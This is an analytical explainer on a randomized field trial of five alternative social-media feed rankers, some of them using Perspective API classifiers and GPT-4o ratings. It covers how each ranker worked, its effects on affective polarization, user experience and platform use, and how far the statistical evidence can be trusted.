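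The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody's feed had changed. This is credible because people were assigned to the groups at random. Dropout can undermine the assumption, for example if a new feed drives away the angriest people and the ordinary feed doesn't.

With thousands of people and three surveys, the researchers made the same comparison with a regression:

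Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is person i's answer in survey t.
- αᵢ is that person's usual level, which absorbs lasting differences between people.
- δₜ is the shift shared by everyone in that survey, such as the effect of the election.
- Dᵢₜ is 1 if the person's new feed has started and 0 if it hasn't.
- β is the effect of the new feed, which is −2 in the example.
- εᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

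To allow for the different start dates, the researchers adjusted their analysis of active time for the calendar date, the number of days since the new feed began and the date each person enrolled. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any extra minutes people spent reading news on election night could look like an effect of whichever feed had started most recently.

In the survey analysis, β is a single average over the midline and final surveys, so it can't show whether an effect grew or faded between November and January. It gives more weight to the midline survey because more people answered it.

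## How did the five tested algorithms work?

The trial's main analysis pools the five rankers into a single treatment, but they changed people's feeds in different ways. Two, which use classifiers from Google Jigsaw, only reordered posts the platform had already selected, while the three contest winners brought in posts from elsewhere. Stray and colleagues describe all five in a supplement to their results.

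| Ranker | What it did | How much it changed | Comments too? | Tailored to each person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Uprank Bridging* | Moved constructive posts up | Posts moved by about 30% of the length of the list | Yes | No |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | Also moved hostile posts down | About the same | Yes | No |
| *Diverse Approval* | Replaced posts about political and social issues | All the posts it identified as such, and at least 15% of the feed | No | No |
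| *Challenging Stereotypes* | Replaced the most political posts | About 20% of the feed | No | Partly |
| *Add News* | Inserted posts from news outlets | Up to 15% of the feed | No | Yes |

The contest winners worked only on Facebook's main feed, Reddit's home page and X's "For you" feed. The Jigsaw rankers worked wherever a platform's algorithm ordered posts or comments, so they could also change which replies people saw first under a political post.

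### Scoring how a post is written

Jigsaw's Perspective API began as a tool for detecting toxic comments. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines these partly as comments likely to make someone leave a discussion. In April 2024 Jigsaw added classifiers for good qualities, such as compassion. According to a TIME article excerpted by The Living Library, each classifier scores a post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to have a particular quality. A compassion score of 0.9 therefore means that the post is very likely to express compassion, not that it expresses a lot of compassion.

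*Uprank Bridging* averages six of these scores and puts the posts with the highest averages first. The theory is that people who see more constructive posts and comments will have more constructive exchanges.

| Attribute | What the classifier looks for | Accuracy (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Specific or well-argued points, made without disrespect or provocation | 0.87 |
| Personal story | An experience that supports the author's point | 0.95 |
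| Affinity | Interests, motives or outlooks that the author shares with someone else | 0.86 |
| Compassion | Concern or support for other people's feelings | 0.91 |
| Respect | Appreciation of another person, or acknowledgement that they have a valid point | 0.96 |
| Curiosity | Questions that aim to understand a person or an idea | 0.87 |

The last column shows how well each classifier agrees with human raters. An AUC of 0.91 means that, given one comment that raters considered compassionate and one that they didn't, the classifier would score the compassionate one higher 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

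Averaging favours posts that may have several good qualities over posts that clearly have one. A post that scores 0.95 for personal story and 0 for the other five qualities averages 0.16, while a post that scores 0.3 on all six averages 0.3. The formula also doesn't account for whether a post is political, so a message thanking hospital nurses could easily outrank a careful argument about taxes.

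On average, the ranker moved a post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. A random shuffle would move it about 17 places, so the new order probably had little in common with the platform's. Someone who read only the first ten posts on X would have seen mostly different posts. On Facebook, they would have seen the same ten in a different order, because the extension sent the first ten posts to the ranker before fetching the rest.

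### Where the scores came from

Jigsaw trained the classifiers by fine-tuning a version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, on comments that people had rated. The comments came from forums including Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, and from Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites from 2015 to 2017. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024) describes how a small team rated 11,973 comments from Civil Comments.

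Eight raters worked part-time for ten weeks. They trained together, helped to revise the definitions and met every week to discuss difficult cases. The researchers measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.63 for curiosity and 0.44 for reasoning, compared with 0.19 and 0.31 in an earlier project whose raters had worked alone. By a common rule of thumb, alpha should be at least 0.67, so even after weeks of discussion the raters often disagreed about what counted as a well-reasoned comment.

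Seven of the eight raters answered a demographic survey. Six described themselves as liberal, one preferred not to say, and all lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. One rater said it was very hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics. If such raters more readily saw respect or reasoning in liberal comments, the classifiers could have learned the same bias, and both Jigsaw rankers would have pushed conservative posts down. Stray and colleagues don't report whether scores differed between liberal and conservative posts, an important gap because the rankers were meant to improve relations between the parties.

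Jigsaw had some evidence that readers notice the difference such scores make. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness, and Interest*, showed 460 American news readers comments from *The New York Times*. Each person saw ten comments on a political opinion piece and ten on a restaurant guide. Some saw comments in the newspaper's own order, while the others saw the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories.

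For the political article, readers found the constructive and curious comments more informative, trustworthy and interesting than the newspaper's selection, and expected less hostility towards newcomers. They also rated the constructive comments as less unfavourable to Republican voters, at 2.62 on a five-point scale compared with 2.24. Personal stories made no significant difference for the political article, but they made the restaurant comments seem more informative. Some people saw emotion or bias in political anecdotes, and many disliked long comments.

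*Uprank Bridging* nevertheless gives personal stories the same weight as reasoning and curiosity. The contrast in the Jigsaw study was much stronger than a feed could offer, because its researchers chose the best ten of 1,317 comments on the political piece, while the ranker had at most 50 posts to work with. The study's readers also judged the comments rather than reporting their own feelings about the other party.

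### Subtracting hostility

A post can be compassionate towards one group and vicious towards another, and *Uprank Bridging* counts only the compassion. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also counts the viciousness:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

- **Bridging** is the average of the same six attributes.
- **Persuasion** covers manipulative rhetoric. It is the average of three numbers: the fearmongering score, the stereotyping score, and the mean of the scores for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. Alienation here means portraying people as inferior or as outsiders.
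- **Toxicity** is the average of four scores: general toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

Suppose post A is a measured account of a neighbour's medical debt. Post B tells a more moving story about the author's own family, then calls the other party's voters murderers. For simplicity, assume that a post's positive attributes all share one score and its negative attributes all share one score.

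| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Every positive attribute | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Every negative attribute | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *Uprank Bridging* | 0.6 | **0.7** |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.05 = **0.5** | 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

*Uprank Bridging* puts post B first, and the other ranker puts post A well ahead.

A single negative attribute has less influence. If post B scored 1 for insults and 0 on every other negative attribute, it would lose only one-eighth of a point and still beat post A, with a score of 0.575. But an insulting post would probably also score high for general toxicity, and a 1 on that attribute would reduce post B's score to 0.45, just below post A's.

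Moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation have the smallest weights, at one-eighteenth each, a third of the weight of compassion. Their scores were so strongly correlated that the team averaged them, which avoids penalising a post three times for much the same thing. But a post that expresses outrage without blaming or belittling anyone is penalised very little.

The team had planned to use more classifiers. It dropped the ones for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language because they flagged too many constructive posts. It also dropped "severe toxicity", which gave nearly the same results as ordinary toxicity. Stray and colleagues don't say why they subtracted half of each negative score, or whether they tried other weights. The accuracy figures measure only how well the classifiers match human raters, so the trial was needed to test whether this combination of scores picks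 posts that make people less hostile.

Neither ranker changed during the trial, so they are easier to interpret than some of the others. They will be harder to reproduce after 31 December 2026, the last day of Perspective API according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and it won't help users move to a replacement.

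*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as the loss of a measurement tool for research on language and AI. Anyone who wants to run the Jigsaw rankers after December will need new classifiers. The comments rated in Minneapolis are public, but they cover only four of the six positive attributes (not affinity or personal stories) and only two negative ones, moral outrage and alienation. A new model would also give different scores, so it couldn't repeat the trial exactly.

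### Replacing politics with posts for both parties

The idea behind *Diverse Approval* is that when both sides value a post, its author probably wrote it with the other side in mind. Such a post also gives the two sides something in common. The ranker applied this idea only to what the team calls civic posts, which are posts about political or social issues:

1. Every six hours, a program collected recent posts from a fixed list of sources. These included news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, state governors, members of Congress and the sources that *Challenging Stereotypes* used.
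2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" the average Democrat and the average Republican would find it. Civic posts with at least 3 for both went into a pool.
3. When a participant opened a feed, a classifier on the team's server picked out the civic posts.
4. The ranker replaced each of them with a post from the pool, in the same position. It favoured posts whose lower rating was higher, used at most one post per source and avoided anything the person had already seen.
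5. If less than 15% of the original posts were civic, it added more from the pool at random positions.

A post rated 4 for both parties therefore had a better chance of appearing than one rated 5 for one party and 3 for the other. Everyone's replacements came from the same pool, so a Democrat and a Republican could see the same ones.

The team's original proposal was more selective. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker proposed in the contest was supposed to replace only civic posts that didn't appeal to both sides, and to choose similar posts as substitutes. The tested version replaced every civic post it found, so a friend's thoughtful post about a school closure would disappear along with partisan attacks. Privacy is a likely reason for the change, since the team could use OpenAI's model on public posts but not on the posts already in someone's feed.

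Most feeds already contained at least 15% civic posts, so the ranker rarely had to add more. It mainly changed which political posts people saw, not how many. This helps the experiment because a feed with less politics might calm people down for reasons unrelated to bridging.

The team trained the classifier from step 3 on 31,359 posts from X that people had labelled for the Milli audit. It classified 89.3% of the posts held back for testing correctly. But most posts aren't civic, so a classifier can have high accuracy while missing many that are. Its F1 score, which combines the share of civic posts it catches with the share of its selections that are civic, was 0.73. If the two shares were equal, it would have missed about a quarter of civic posts, and about a quarter of the posts it selected for replacement would not have been civic. The test covered only X, and the classifier may have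 done worse on Facebook and Reddit.

The team didn't systematically validate GPT-4o-mini's ratings, although the whole method depends on them. The prompt's wording is also a concern because the model gave one number for all three qualities, even though "valuable" suggests approval and people can find a post engaging because it infuriates them. A post about a scandal involving a politician both parties dislike might score well without improving relations between the parties.

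The ranker also changed while the trial was running:

- **12 to 21 October:** the minimum share of civic posts rose to 20%, then went back to 15%.
- **21 October:** the team fixed a bug that had left feeds unchanged for anyone who used the old twitter.com address instead of x.com.
- **26 October:** the pool began to include news sources with a wider range of political slants.
- **7 November:** the maximum age of a new post fell from five days to one, so that people wouldn't see stale election coverage.
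- **14 November:** GPT-4o-mini began to filter out state and local politics. The team didn't systematically validate this filter either.

The pool therefore changed three days before the midline survey opened and twice more before the final survey. Any estimate for *Diverse Approval* averages over several versions of the algorithm.

### Surprising validators

*Challenging Stereotypes* tries to correct mistaken beliefs about what members of each party think. Research cited by Stray and colleagues finds that people imagine the other party to be more extreme and more uniform than it is, and overestimate how extreme and undemocratic the other party believes *them* to be. They also expect their own side to punish anyone who engages with opponents, though people who do so often gain respect.

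*Challenging Stereotypes* draws on the idea of a "surprising validator", a credible source who endorses a view that people associate with the other side. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by the economist Edward Glaeser and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Republicans can dismiss a Democratic senator's praise for a Democratic climate bill as what Democrats always say, but the same praise is harder to dismiss when it comes from a Republican rancher. The algorithm also looks for the reverse, an opponent who contributes something to the reader's own side of a debate. Both kinds of post show that people don't always hold the views their party label suggests.

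The team asked the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude to suggest sources in politics, entertainment, technology, journalism and academia. It added popular accounts that the suggested Twitter accounts followed, then discarded sources that rarely produced suitable posts. This left 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 Twitter accounts and 95 Reddit communities.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, assessed each new post from these sources using one long prompt. The software first removed posts that were too niche, frivolous, conspiratorial or gloomy, or that were strongly partisan in either direction. Team members had set the cut-offs by looking at posts with different scores and deciding which were fit to show. Some cut-offs were loose. For example, a post could score up to 0.66 for provoking outrage and still qualify.

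Each remaining post then got two scores:

- **Surprise**, from 0 to 1, for how far the post challenged political stereotypes. The prompt's examples included Texas producing more solar energy than California, and a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- **Mismatch**, from 0 to about 0.9, for how far the post departed from what its source usually says, as judged by one particular reader. The software compared the reader's survey answers on nine issues, such as abortion, immigration and climate change, with the positions of the post and of the source's other posts.

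For example, a liberal reader might agree with nearly everything a page publishes. If that page posts an argument for lower immigration, the reader trusts the source but not the message, so the mismatch is high. It is also high when a page the reader usually disagrees with publishes something they support.

A post's final score was the higher of its surprise and mismatch scores. Mismatch scores went no higher than about 0.9, so the most surprising posts always came first. The contest entry had focused entirely on mismatches between the reader, the source and the post, whereas the tested ranker put posts that might surprise anyone ahead of posts chosen for a particular reader.

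When someone opened a feed, a fast classifier found the 20% of posts that were most political, and the ranker replaced them with posts from the queue, alternating between liberal and conservative ones. Because this share was fixed, the ranker replaced ten posts in a batch of 50 even if none of them were political. *Challenging Stereotypes* could therefore show political posts to people who had avoided them. *Diverse Approval* required only 15% political content, which feeds usually already had.

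The theory depends on the reader trusting the messenger, and the sources that supplied the most top-scoring posts don't fit it neatly. On Facebook they included *The Hill*, Fox News and the *Daily Beast*, and on Twitter, Fox News and *Politico*. A Fox News report that a Democrat has broken with the party over the border may be ideologically surprising, but many Democrats would see it as another Fox News attack on Democrats. For them, the validator would have to be the politician in the story, which requires reading past the outlet's name.

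Stray and colleagues give no accuracy figures for GPT-4o's judgements of surprise, and don't report asking readers whether the posts surprised them. The researchers also prompted GPT-4o to judge whether each post promoted trust or understanding across the political spectrum. That judgement doesn't appear in the published list of filters or in the formula for the final score, so a post could reach people's feeds for being surprising even if GPT-4o judged that it promoted neither trust nor understanding.

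The software that sent new posts to GPT-4o was broken from around 12 January until 28 January. During that time, the ranker kept showing posts more than three days old, which it would normally have discarded. Most of the final survey took place while people were seeing these old posts.

### Adding news without removing anything

*Add News* is meant mainly to make people better informed and more interested in politics, whereas the other four rankers are meant to reduce polarization. The team still had some reason to expect it to affect polarization, because an earlier field experiment found such an effect when Facebook users subscribed to news outlets with opposing political views.

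The ranker draws on 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both consider highly reliable. A quarter of the posts it samples come from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. On Facebook and X, it collects posts from the outlets' own accounts. On Reddit, it looks in news communities for posts that link to the outlets.

It then matches the news to each person's interests:

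1. It takes 50 posts at random from those that the platform has recently served to the person.
2. A language model turns these posts and all the candidate news posts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
3. For each of the 50 posts, the software finds the five news posts closest in meaning and gives each of them one point.
4. It shuffles the 50 news posts with the most points and puts them in a queue for the person's feed.

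If 12 of someone's 50 posts are about a hurricane, a news report on the storm might be among the closest matches for all 12 and get 12 points, while a report on a trade dispute might get none. The method doesn't require judging whether a post is political, constructive or agreeable to both parties, so it avoids the doubtful classifications that the other rankers rely on.

Matching by topic could work against the ranker's other aims, though. The pool of news is politically balanced, but the software doesn't enforce that balance when choosing posts for each person. Someone whose feed is full of complaints about illegal immigration may mostly get reports from the outlets that cover it most. Someone who reads only about basketball may get basketball news, which would do little for their political knowledge. Stray and colleagues don't report how balanced each participant's news was, or whether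 participants found it relevant.

News could make up no more than 15% of the posts a person saw in a day. The ranker added news without removing anything, so participants still saw their friends' political posts and their usual arguments. On Facebook, the program that collected news stopped working around the week of the midline survey. The ranker could still use older posts that had already been collected, but it is uncertain how much news Facebook participants saw at that point.

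### Which of these rankers are bridging?

Only *Diverse Approval* fits the strict definition of bridging as approval across groups. The Jigsaw rankers have "bridging" in their names, but they score how a post is written and don't use data on who likes it. *Challenging Stereotypes* favors surprising posts, which may annoy both parties. *Add News* relies on experts' ratings of news outlets, and one party may deeply distrust some of those outlets.

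A looser definition of bridging would also include the Jigsaw rankers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes diverse approval as the most widely used form of bridging and the one with the most evidence behind it, but lists classifiers and user surveys among the alternatives. The distinction between these forms matters because most of the evidence from Community Notes and Polis concerns real votes by people who disagree, and four of the five rankers don't try to measure or predict agreement.

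*Diverse Approval* doesn't use votes either. It relies on a language model's guess about two imaginary average voters, so the trial didn't test the vote-based bridging that X and Polis use. Collecting votes would have been difficult because each arm had only 1,312 to 1,444 people across three platforms, and few of them would have seen the same ordinary post.

The posts that *Diverse Approval* inserted are an exception, because they all came from one shared pool. Researchers could use the recorded reactions to check whether Democrats and Republicans both responded well to the posts GPT-4o-mini had chosen for them. When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announced its results, the team had not yet started analysing the posts' text.

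## What did the trial find?

The new feeds reduced affective polarization slightly. Across all five arms, the polarization index fell by 0.027 SD relative to the control group. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial with other people, was 0.012. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, which here means a fall of between 0.003 and 0.051 SD. This range narrowly excludes zero, so the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. An effect of 0.027 SD would move someone in the middle of the population past about 1 in 100 others.

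In the table, standard errors are in brackets and results significant at the 5% level are in bold. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and active time is in minutes a day. A negative value is an improvement for polarization but a worse result for user experience.

| | Polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit | Time on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
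| **All five arms** | **−0.027** (0.012) | **−0.038** (0.012) | **−0.37** (0.13) | **+0.32** (0.08) | **−0.20** (0.07) | −0.19 (0.11) |
| *Add News* | **−0.044** (0.017) | **−0.068** (0.018) | **−0.38** (0.10) | +0.19 (0.10) | −0.04 (0.06) | −0.03 (0.17) |
| *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* | **−0.042** (0.017) | −0.016 (0.019) | **−0.37** (0.12) | **+0.48** (0.09) | **−0.22** (0.07) | −0.06 (0.15) |
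| *Challenging Stereotypes* | −0.020 (0.019) | **−0.064** (0.017) | **−0.46** (0.09) | **+0.36** (0.08) | −0.14 (0.08) | +0.06 (0.12) |
| *Uprank Bridging* | −0.015 (0.019) | −0.025 (0.019) | −0.30 (0.17) | +0.15 (0.09) | −0.19 (0.12) | −0.26 (0.15) |
| *Diverse Approval* | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.010 (0.018) | +0.06 (0.09) | **−0.51** (0.08) | +0.01 (0.04) | **−0.30** (0.14) |

### How feelings about the parties changed

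The gap on the feeling thermometer narrowed by 1.5 degrees (standard error 0.8) from an average of about 40. People also rated how comfortable they would be with friends from each party on a seven-point scale, and the gap between those ratings narrowed by 0.065 points from an average of 1.5. Neither change is significant at the 5% level on its own, although the thermometer change is significant at the 10% level. The index that combines the two measures is significant at the 5% level.

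The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compares the 1.5 degrees with the long-term rise in American polarization. At 0.6 degrees a year, polarization would take about two and a half years to rise by that much. This fairly conveys the size of the effect, but about 96% of the gap remained.

Participants' attitudes to the other party warmed by 0.025 SD (standard error 0.017), and their attitudes to their own party cooled by 0.028 SD (0.020). Neither change is statistically significant on its own. If both estimates are right, the feeds narrowed the gap about equally by making people fonder of the other party and less fond of their own. The change in the index was similar for Republicans (−0.032 SD) and Democrats (−0.026 SD).

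The thermometer result looks larger than the index result of 0.027 when both are in SDs. The thermometer gap had an SD of 35 degrees across participants, so 1.5 degrees is 0.042 SD. The index result looks smaller because the researchers apparently averaged four standardized answers without rescaling the average, which varies less than a single answer does. This affects comparisons between the 0.027 and results from experiments that used the thermometer alone.

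The index result barely changes if the sample includes everyone who kept the extension for two days, or only those who kept it for two weeks. It falls to −0.015 SD (0.016) and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers leave out everyone who had used X before the feeds changed. Leaving them out also removes nearly half of the survey answers, so this change is weak evidence that the effect depended on X.

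### Which rankers worked?

All five estimates point towards less polarization, but only those for *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* are significant. The first column of the table doesn't reliably show which rankers worked better, because the best and worst estimates differ by 0.033 SD and a rough calculation puts the margin of error on that difference at 0.04 SD. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge acknowledges that the trial was too small to tell the rankers apart.

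This uncertainty affects the comparison between the two Jigsaw rankers. The one that also demoted hostile posts had an estimated effect almost three times as large as the other's. The researchers suggest that demoting outrage may be important for reducing polarization. *Upranking Civility*, an entry in the non-profit Prosocial Design Network's library of design ideas, describes the evidence for *Uprank Bridging* as a single null result and adds that promoting civil posts may not be enough without also demoting hostile ones.

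Both readings are reasonable guesses, but *Uprank Bridging* could have worked as well as the other Jigsaw ranker, because the likely range for its effect runs from a fall of 0.052 SD to a rise of 0.022 SD. The team had also planned to analyse the two rankers together, and their combined effect was −0.029 SD (0.015), significant only at the 10% level.

*Add News* shows that a feed can reduce polarization without demoting anything, because it left all the existing posts in place. It did less well at its main purpose, as its participants scored slightly worse than the control group at telling real headlines from altered ones, by 0.089 SD (0.066), though that difference could easily be chance.

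*Diverse Approval*, the only ranker that fits the strict definition of bridging, had the smallest estimated effect. Its late start doesn't explain this, since *Add News* began on the same dates. The likely range for the effect of *Diverse Approval* extends to a fall of 0.046 SD, so the trial doesn't confirm that this form of bridging reduces polarization, but the effect could be as large as that of *Add News*.

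### Trust rose, but most other attitudes stayed the same

Social trust rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.06 SD (standard error 0.03). On the questionnaire, 0 meant that most people can be trusted and 100 that you can't be too careful, so the researchers must have reversed the answers before reporting a rise. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the largest effect on trust, 0.097 SD (0.041), and the only one significant at the 5% level. The researchers see the result as a sign that people came to view those outside their own party more favourably, which fits the thermometer answers.

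The other outcomes closest to polarization didn't detectably change:

- **Intergroup empathy:** +0.012 SD (0.028)
- **Support for partisan violence:** +0.020 SD (0.018)
- **Belief that opponents support violence:** +0.018 SD (0.027)

People felt slightly warmer towards the other side but didn't find it noticeably easier to see their opponents' point of view. But these estimates don't rule out changes as small as the one in polarization. The range for empathy, for example, includes a rise of up to 0.067 SD.

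There was also no detectable effect on well-being, at −0.003 SD (0.019), and this estimate is precise enough that an average effect larger than about 0.04 SD is unlikely. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* showed no effect on well-being either. However, in a separate six-week trial, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts altogether worsened anxiety and depression, possibly by making people lonelier.

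The result for news knowledge, −0.024 SD (0.046), is much less certain, and the effect may differ by party. Republicans with new feeds scored 0.147 SD (0.057) lower on the headline quiz than Republicans in the control group, while Democrats with new feeds scored slightly but not significantly higher than their control group. The researchers compared eight outcomes by party, race and gender, making 24 comparisons, so at least one would probably look significant by chance. Still, the result should be tested again, because a feed that left one party's supporters less informed would be a serious problem.

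The trial provides almost no evidence on negative emotions, because the short surveys inside the feed collected only about 2,300 answers about them. The estimated effect was close to zero on a five-point scale, but the standard error was 0.28, so the trial could have missed a change of half a point.

### Why people reported worse experiences

The Neely index of good and bad experiences on social media fell by 0.038 SD (standard error 0.012). The evidence that experiences worsened is statistically stronger than the evidence that polarization fell, because the estimate is about three standard errors from zero instead of about two.

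Two of the index's four questions ask about good experiences and two about bad ones. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables*, the team originally planned to use one question of each kind to measure well-being and the other two to measure the quality of information. The researchers describe the fall in the index as an increase in negative experiences. But they don't report the four answers separately, so people may instead have had fewer good experiences.

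*Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the fall. The researchers say they don't know why, but they and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge offer several possible explanations:

- **Bad news.** Earlier research links negative news to negative emotions, and reading more about the other party may be depressing even if it makes people less hostile. This fits *Add News* well.
- **Unwelcome surprises.** Posts that contradict people's beliefs can be unpleasant to read. *Challenging Stereotypes* chose posts partly for that quality.
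- **Missing posts.** A ranker may have removed posts from friends and favourite accounts to make room for posts from strangers. This can't explain the result for *Add News*, which removed nothing. *Diverse Approval* did replace political posts, yet its Neely score hardly moved.
- **Too little testing.** The lack of user testing before the trial may have left annoying faults in the rankers. But all five had this problem, so it doesn't explain why only two did clearly worse.

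The deterioration was significantly greater among Democrats (−0.050 SD) than among Republicans (−0.015 SD). Extra political news may have been especially unwelcome to people whose candidate had just lost a presidential election, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the best overall survey results. It significantly reduced polarization and raised social trust, without a significant fall in the Neely index. It was one of the two rankers that introduced no unfamiliar posts. Future trials could test whether people tolerate reordered feeds more readily than feeds with added posts.

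### How much people used each platform

The pooled results show people spending less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. The changes are small in absolute terms but larger as a share of average use:

- **Facebook:** 22 seconds less a day, or about 7%
- **Reddit:** 12 seconds less, or about 11%
- **X:** 19 seconds more, or about 11%
- **All three together:** 11 seconds less, or about 2%

The averages are low because they include days when people didn't open a platform and people who never used it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev preregistered the total across the three platforms as the main measure of active time. That total fell, but the drop is significant only at the 10% level.

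These pooled time figures probably describe only the two Jigsaw rankers. On every platform they are within 0.001 minutes of the combined results for those two arms, even though *Diverse Approval* had the opposite effect on X. The start dates seem to be the reason. The analysis compares people on the same calendar date who have had their new feed for the same number of days. Control participants had no new feed, so the researchers gave them a nominal start date, which was 6 September for anyone who had joined at least two weeks earlier. The Jigsaw arms began that day, but the other three began a month later, so there was almost nobody in the control group to compare them with.

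The estimates for individual arms avoid this problem because the researchers moved the control group's nominal start date to match each arm. A simple average of the five arms gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X, −0.12 on Reddit and −0.12 overall. The directions are the same, but the gain on X is less than half as large.

The totals are harder to interpret than the three platform figures because they don't equal their sum. For *Challenging Stereotypes*, the platform figures add up to −0.25 minutes, but the published total is +0.06. The researchers don't explain the difference.

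### The exception on X

Four rankers appeared to increase time on X, two of them significantly. *Diverse Approval* cut time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17%. It made no clear difference on Facebook or Reddit, so total use fell by about 4%. It was the only ranker to reduce total use by an amount significant at the 5% level.

Its participants also made 0.55 fewer likes, shares and other reactions a day across the three platforms, a fall of about 9%. *Challenging Stereotypes* raised reactions by 0.64 a day, or 11%, but people in that arm reported worse experiences. A platform that judged the two rankers by reactions alone would therefore prefer the one that users liked less. Milli and colleagues found the same conflict between engagement and stated preferences on Twitter.

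The Prosocial Ranking Challenge says the reason X differed from the other platforms is unknown. In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X had pushed infuriating content so far that the new feeds came as a respite, while Facebook and Reddit hadn't yet reached that point. This would explain why the ranker that demoted hostile posts produced the largest gain. It fits less well with the result for *Diverse Approval*, which replaced the political posts on X with ones meant to suit both parties and drove people away. They may have missed the accounts they had come to read, although *Challenging Stereotypes* also replaced political posts, and time on X rose.

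The increase came from people who already used X regularly. When the researchers left out everyone who had spent more than five minutes a week on X, the increase disappeared and total use across the three platforms fell significantly.

### Can a platform reduce polarization without losing users?

The researchers argue that ranking changes made for reasons other than keeping people on the platform reduced use on Facebook but not on X. Platforms want people to stay, so one would expect their algorithms to be close to the best possible at keeping them, and any such change to reduce use. Because this didn't happen on X, the researchers argue that we can't assume every platform is on the "Pareto frontier" between what is good for business and what is good for society. A feed is on that frontier if nobody can improve it on one count without making it worse on the other. If a different ranking reduces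 hostility and also keeps people on the site longer, the original feed wasn't on the frontier.

The result for *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* supports this argument for X, where active time rose by 16%. But the polarization estimate covers people's use of all three platforms, so it doesn't show that the change on X alone would have made them less hostile. Stafford also points out that use fell on two of the three platforms, although the paper's title emphasizes preserving engagement.

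A small change in the total also doesn't show how a company would be affected, because no company owns all three platforms. Facebook would gain nothing from extra minutes on X. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* barely changed the total, but it cut active time on Facebook by about 7%. The likely range for its effect on the total runs from a loss of about 4% to a gain of about 3%, and platforms care about much smaller differences, as Facebook's bridging test on comments showed.

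## How far can the findings be trusted, and do other experiments agree?

Affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, which was barely statistically significant and much smaller than the effects the organisers designed the trial to detect. On its own, this would be weak evidence that a feed can make people less hostile. Other field experiments make it more believable, especially one that moved hostile posts up or down on X.

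### A trial built for larger effects

The organisers planned a sample large enough to give a single arm an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD, almost four times the effect they found. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gave entrants this figure, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev left the field for the smallest detectable effect blank in the preregistration.

The estimates turned out more precise than the plan assumed, mainly because the researchers compared each person's later answers with their own earlier ones. The polarization index also varies less than a single survey answer does. An effect has an 80% chance of reaching significance when it is about 2.8 times its standard error, which gives these rough limits for polarization:

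| Comparison with the control group | Standard error | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.027 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm | about 0.018 | 0.050 SD | 32% |
| All five arms | 0.012 | 0.034 SD | 61% |

If the true effect is 0.027 SD, a trial like this one would fail to detect it about four times in ten, even with all the arms pooled.

Given these odds, one or two of the five rankers would typically reach significance if all five had the same true effect of 0.027 SD. Two did, so five equally good rankers could easily have produced the results for single arms.

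An arm needed an estimate of at least 0.033 SD to be significant, which is more than the average for all five arms. The arms that reached significance therefore probably had estimates that happened to come out high. In a repeat of the trial, the effects of *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* would probably be smaller than the published 0.044 and 0.042 SD.

All five estimates point towards less polarization, which Stray and colleagues find encouraging. But this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five arms share one control group. If people in that group happened to become slightly more hostile, every ranker would seem to work. Five useless rankers would all appear to reduce polarization in about one in 32 trials if each had its own control group, but in about one in 9 if they shared a control group twice the size of each arm.

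### Ten chances to find something

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the feeds had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. But the more outcomes a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by chance. If a team tested ten unrelated outcomes and the feeds had no effect, this would happen in about 40% of trials.

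The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy for multiple testing, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The table applies it to the three smallest p-values among the primary outcomes, calculated from the published estimates. The correction assumes ten tests, counting the Neely index as one and active time and reactions as two.

| Outcome | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
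| User experience (Neely index) | 0.0015 | 0.015 |
| Affective polarization | 0.024 | 0.24 |
| Active time on all three platforms | 0.085 | 0.85 |

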